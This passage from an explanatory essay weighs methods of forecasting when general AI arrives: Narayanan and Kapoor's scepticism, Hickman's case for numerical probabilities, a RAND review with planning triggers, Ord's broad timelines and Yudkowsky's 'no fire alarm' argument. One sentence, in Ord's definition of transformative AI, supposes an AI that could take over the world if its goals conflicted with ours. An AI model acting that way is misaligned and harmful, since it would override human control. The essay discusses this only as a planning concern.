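Narayanan and Kapoor add that any allowance for unknown unknowns is also a guess, because a model can't be used to calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. They regard extinction from AI as what Knight called uncertainty rather than risk.

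### How much of the argument applies to dates?

The difficulty with rare events mostly disappears, because forecasters usually put the chance of general AI within the next few decades well above 1% and well below 99%, where ordinary scoring works much better. Forecasters also have several reference classes for dates, though these suggest different dates. But the lack of a theory is just as serious, since nobody knows how much computing power general AI needs or which ideas are missing.

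Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. They accept that people who predicted past milestones well are more likely to predict future ones well. But they object that forecasters have to define general AI narrowly to make it measurable. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think reveal little about whether AI can replace workers.

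*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that no single event would show that somebody has built general AI, the way a nuclear explosion shows that somebody has built a bomb. A definition based on test scores is too easy to satisfy. One based on AI's economic effects could be applied only years after the system was built, because those effects also depend on laws, products and customers.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on allowing for a wrong model, gives a partial answer in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can still usefully plan to rope themselves together before they reach it. He adds that the idea of general AI becomes less useful as we approach it, and thinks it is already "a bit misty".

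Vagueness therefore harms some forecasts more than others. Suppose some people will say general AI arrived in 2028 and others will say 2032. A forecast of 50% by 2030 will have no agreed result, but a forecast of 1% by 2040 will look bad to everybody.

### The ladder of generality

In June 2024, about a month before their essay on extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor described the history of AI as a ladder of generality. Each step makes it easier to get a computer to do a new task. One early step was from machines built for one job to computers that could run any program, and the latest was to language models that follow instructions in ordinary words. An unknown number of steps remain before AI can do any paid job as well as any person. They think AI researchers have always been terrible at predicting how far the current step would take them, what the next would be and when it would come.

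A trend doesn't show when it is about to end. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s, and the clock speeds of computer processors levelled off in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster could not have predicted either change from the earlier figures.

A forecaster can still account for not knowing how many steps remain. Suppose each step takes five years, and she thinks any number of remaining steps from one to five is equally likely. Ten years is enough for two steps, so she gives general AI a 40% chance by then. If she instead thinks any number from one to ten is equally likely, the chance is 20%. Raising the maximum from five to ten halves her forecast, and she has little evidence for choosing either number.

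But not knowing how many steps remain is no reason to think there are many. Within about six months of that essay, developers introduced reasoning models, which made AI much better at mathematics and programming. Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether these models count as a new step or a continuation of the old one.

### What does a refusal imply?

People who won't give a probability for the arrival of general AI still have to decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose a government can spend £10 million on preparations that will save £200 million if general AI arrives within five years, and will otherwise be wasted. On cost alone, it should spend the money if the chance is above 5%. A minister who says that the date is unknowable and spends nothing is acting as if the chance is below 5%. The minister may have other reasons, such as a lack of public support, so the decision doesn't prove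 what he believes.

A reader made a related objection in the comments on the extinction essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could claim that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk if the risk was so hard to estimate. They had partly answered this in a footnote, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make their prediction more certain.

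Hickman replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked for Metaculus, so she had an interest in defending forecasts. She pointed out that they had described the risk in words such as "negligible", which express a probability without giving a number. A survey of 23 NATO officers had shown how differently people understand such phrases.

Nobody can score a vague forecast. If someone says that general AI "could well" arrive by 2030, no outcome will count against the forecast. If she says 40%, it can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She gets 0.36 if general AI arrives by 2030 and 0.16 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Her average score over a hundred questions is much better evidence of her skill than a single score.

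Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Metaculus forecast was 34% on 15 December, when *Foreign Policy* published an article calling an attack unlikely. It was 45% on 28 January and rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Readers could follow the changing number more easily than a series of conflicting articles. But this is one success, chosen by an advocate. Forecasters of wars also have many earlier wars to compare and can watch troops gathering at a border.

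Another of her examples shows, apparently by accident, why numbers are useful. She imagines someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which that person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures contradict each other. The cyberattack alone makes the chance of catastrophe at least

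0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. If the person had said "negligible", "very worried" and "unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the particular probabilities people give for extinction have too little evidence behind them to justify a policy. They say they largely agree with Scott Alexander, who has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Some defenders of probabilities misread their objection. The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a single event.

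### Why can't anyone check the forecasts?

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods. They found that surveys of experts, prediction sites and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They think this agreement strengthens the case for expecting general AI sooner, though the methods are less independent than they look, because the people using them saw the same new AI systems and many had read each other's forecasts.

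Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to test calibration. Most recent forecasts name years that haven't come yet. Even when general AI arrives, that single event will settle thousands of forecasts at once. Suppose Ann gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and Ben gives it 20%. Ann will have given the outcome 2.5 times the probability Ben did if it arrives by then, and Ben will have given the outcome 1.6 times the probability Ann did if it doesn't. Neither result would be good evidence about who forecasts better.

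Forecasters can test themselves on smaller questions, such as when AI will reach a given score on a benchmark. But according to the review, leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release because AI systems score close to the maximum. Forecasters who are good at predicting benchmark scores also may not be good at predicting when AI can do most intellectual work.

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters who use the same definition of general AI still disagree a lot, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data. They attribute the disagreement to different views on whether current methods can keep improving enough, how fast AI's abilities will grow, and how quickly AI will change the economy. The last matters less if a forecast is only about the first system to reach general AI.

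People who disagree about what a test measures can draw very different conclusions from the same result. Suppose two researchers each start with a 20% chance of general AI within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then an AI system passes a hard mathematics test. The first thinks the test measures general reasoning, so she considers this result four times as likely if general AI is that close as if it isn't. Her odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. The second thinks developers trained the system for this kind of test, so he considers the result only 1.25 times as likely. His odds become 1.25 to 4, or about 24%. More test results may move their estimates further apart, because they disagree about what the results mean.

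Sarma and colleagues disclose at the start of the RAND review that three language models did the main drafting, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. This is no reason to reject the findings, but the surveys and models that the review summarises are better evidence than the summary.

### Plans with triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government could similarly prepare both for general AI arriving in the next few years and for it arriving much later, and decide in advance what would make it change its plans.

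The review suggests two such triggers. A government should reconsider its plans for a late arrival if AI can, without help, complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The right time to act also depends on the policy. A government can wait for changes in the job market before it retrains workers, but it needs to improve security when AI acquires a dangerous ability.

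It is hard for outsiders to check whether a trigger has been met, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed. A government relying on public information might not learn that AI companies had automated half their research until long afterwards. Planners also can't set triggers for developments they haven't thought of. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many indicators, partly to catch sudden jumps that a trend would not show.

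Planning with scenarios doesn't remove the need for probabilities either. Somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how to divide the budget between them. A government that spends equally on preparing for general AI in 2028 and in 2060 has made a judgment about both dates, even if it never states a probability.

### Broad forecasts

Ord thinks nearly everyone should spread their forecast over a very wide range of dates. His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median date is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years from now, and about a 20% chance within five years.

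One of his reasons is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone sure of a narrow range must think that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it is mistaken, although those people may have information that he or she lacks. This argument depends on whose opinions count, since a group of AI company founders would give different dates from a group of economists. Averaging people's opinions also can't correct a mistake that they all share.

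Ord's other reason is that many forecasters with well-known dates already have broad ranges. When he wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord argues that anyone who heard "four years" would think Kokotajlo meant three to five, when he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

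Predicting a specific year can also damage a forecaster's reputation. Many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and Ord expects them to dismiss the forecasters if nothing dramatic happens that year. Giving a range of dates along with the median would reduce this problem, though it would make a less striking headline.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns officials not to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever arrival date they like. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the 80% chance that it won't. Waiting for certainty is also a choice, and certainty will probably come too late for careful preparation.

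He wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival, when the world will be least ready. But he thinks the people who already work on AI's risks may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

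The choice of project can depend on the probability. Suppose a book would do 3 units of good if it came out before general AI arrived, and a series of short articles would do 2 units straight away. On Ord's figures, the book is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units, so he should write it. For someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 55%, the book is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, so the articles are the better choice. The book is better for anyone who puts the chance below a third. A rough probability is therefore enough for most people to decide, but not for someone who puts the chance at "about a third".

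This comparison also assumes that the articles are equally useful whenever AI arrives. Short projects have an advantage, because work aimed at an early arrival often remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work that takes ten years is wasted if AI comes in five. But plans made for today's companies, laws and politicians may be useless by 2040, which favours projects that don't depend on them.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind chose to prepare for powerful AI without settling on a date. In its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it said the timing was highly uncertain but found 2030 plausible. It therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, with protections it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. It concentrated on protections that fit the way developers already train AI.

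This plan needs only a judgment that early arrival is likely enough to matter, not a median date. It is less well suited to unknown unknowns about how general AI will be built, because protections designed for current training methods may not work on an AI built with a method nobody has thought of.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1960s experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

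Yudkowsky concluded that people look to others to see whether it is acceptable to react. A fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for general AI, because researchers would still disagree about the date shortly before it arrived.

He also argued that not knowing how to build something is no evidence that it is far away, because an invention can seem decades away even to its inventors until they work out the last part. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

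Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, then hears most experts say it is decades away. If experts would say this 90% of the time when it is close and 95% of the time when it isn't, her forecast should fall only to 19%. It should fall much further if she thinks experts can usually tell when general AI is close.

Forecasts can also be too early. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people sometimes say "fifty years" when the true wait is longer, so an expert's scepticism is not evidence that general AI is near. People remember the story about Wright because he was wrong. Simon, Good and the makers of driverless cars wrongly thought that they could see the last piece.

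RAND's triggers are an attempt to agree on a fire alarm in advance. They will work only if people still accept them once AI has met them. After a computer beat the world chess champion, many people decided that chess required less intelligence than they had thought, and a government could decide the same about software projects that take several weeks.
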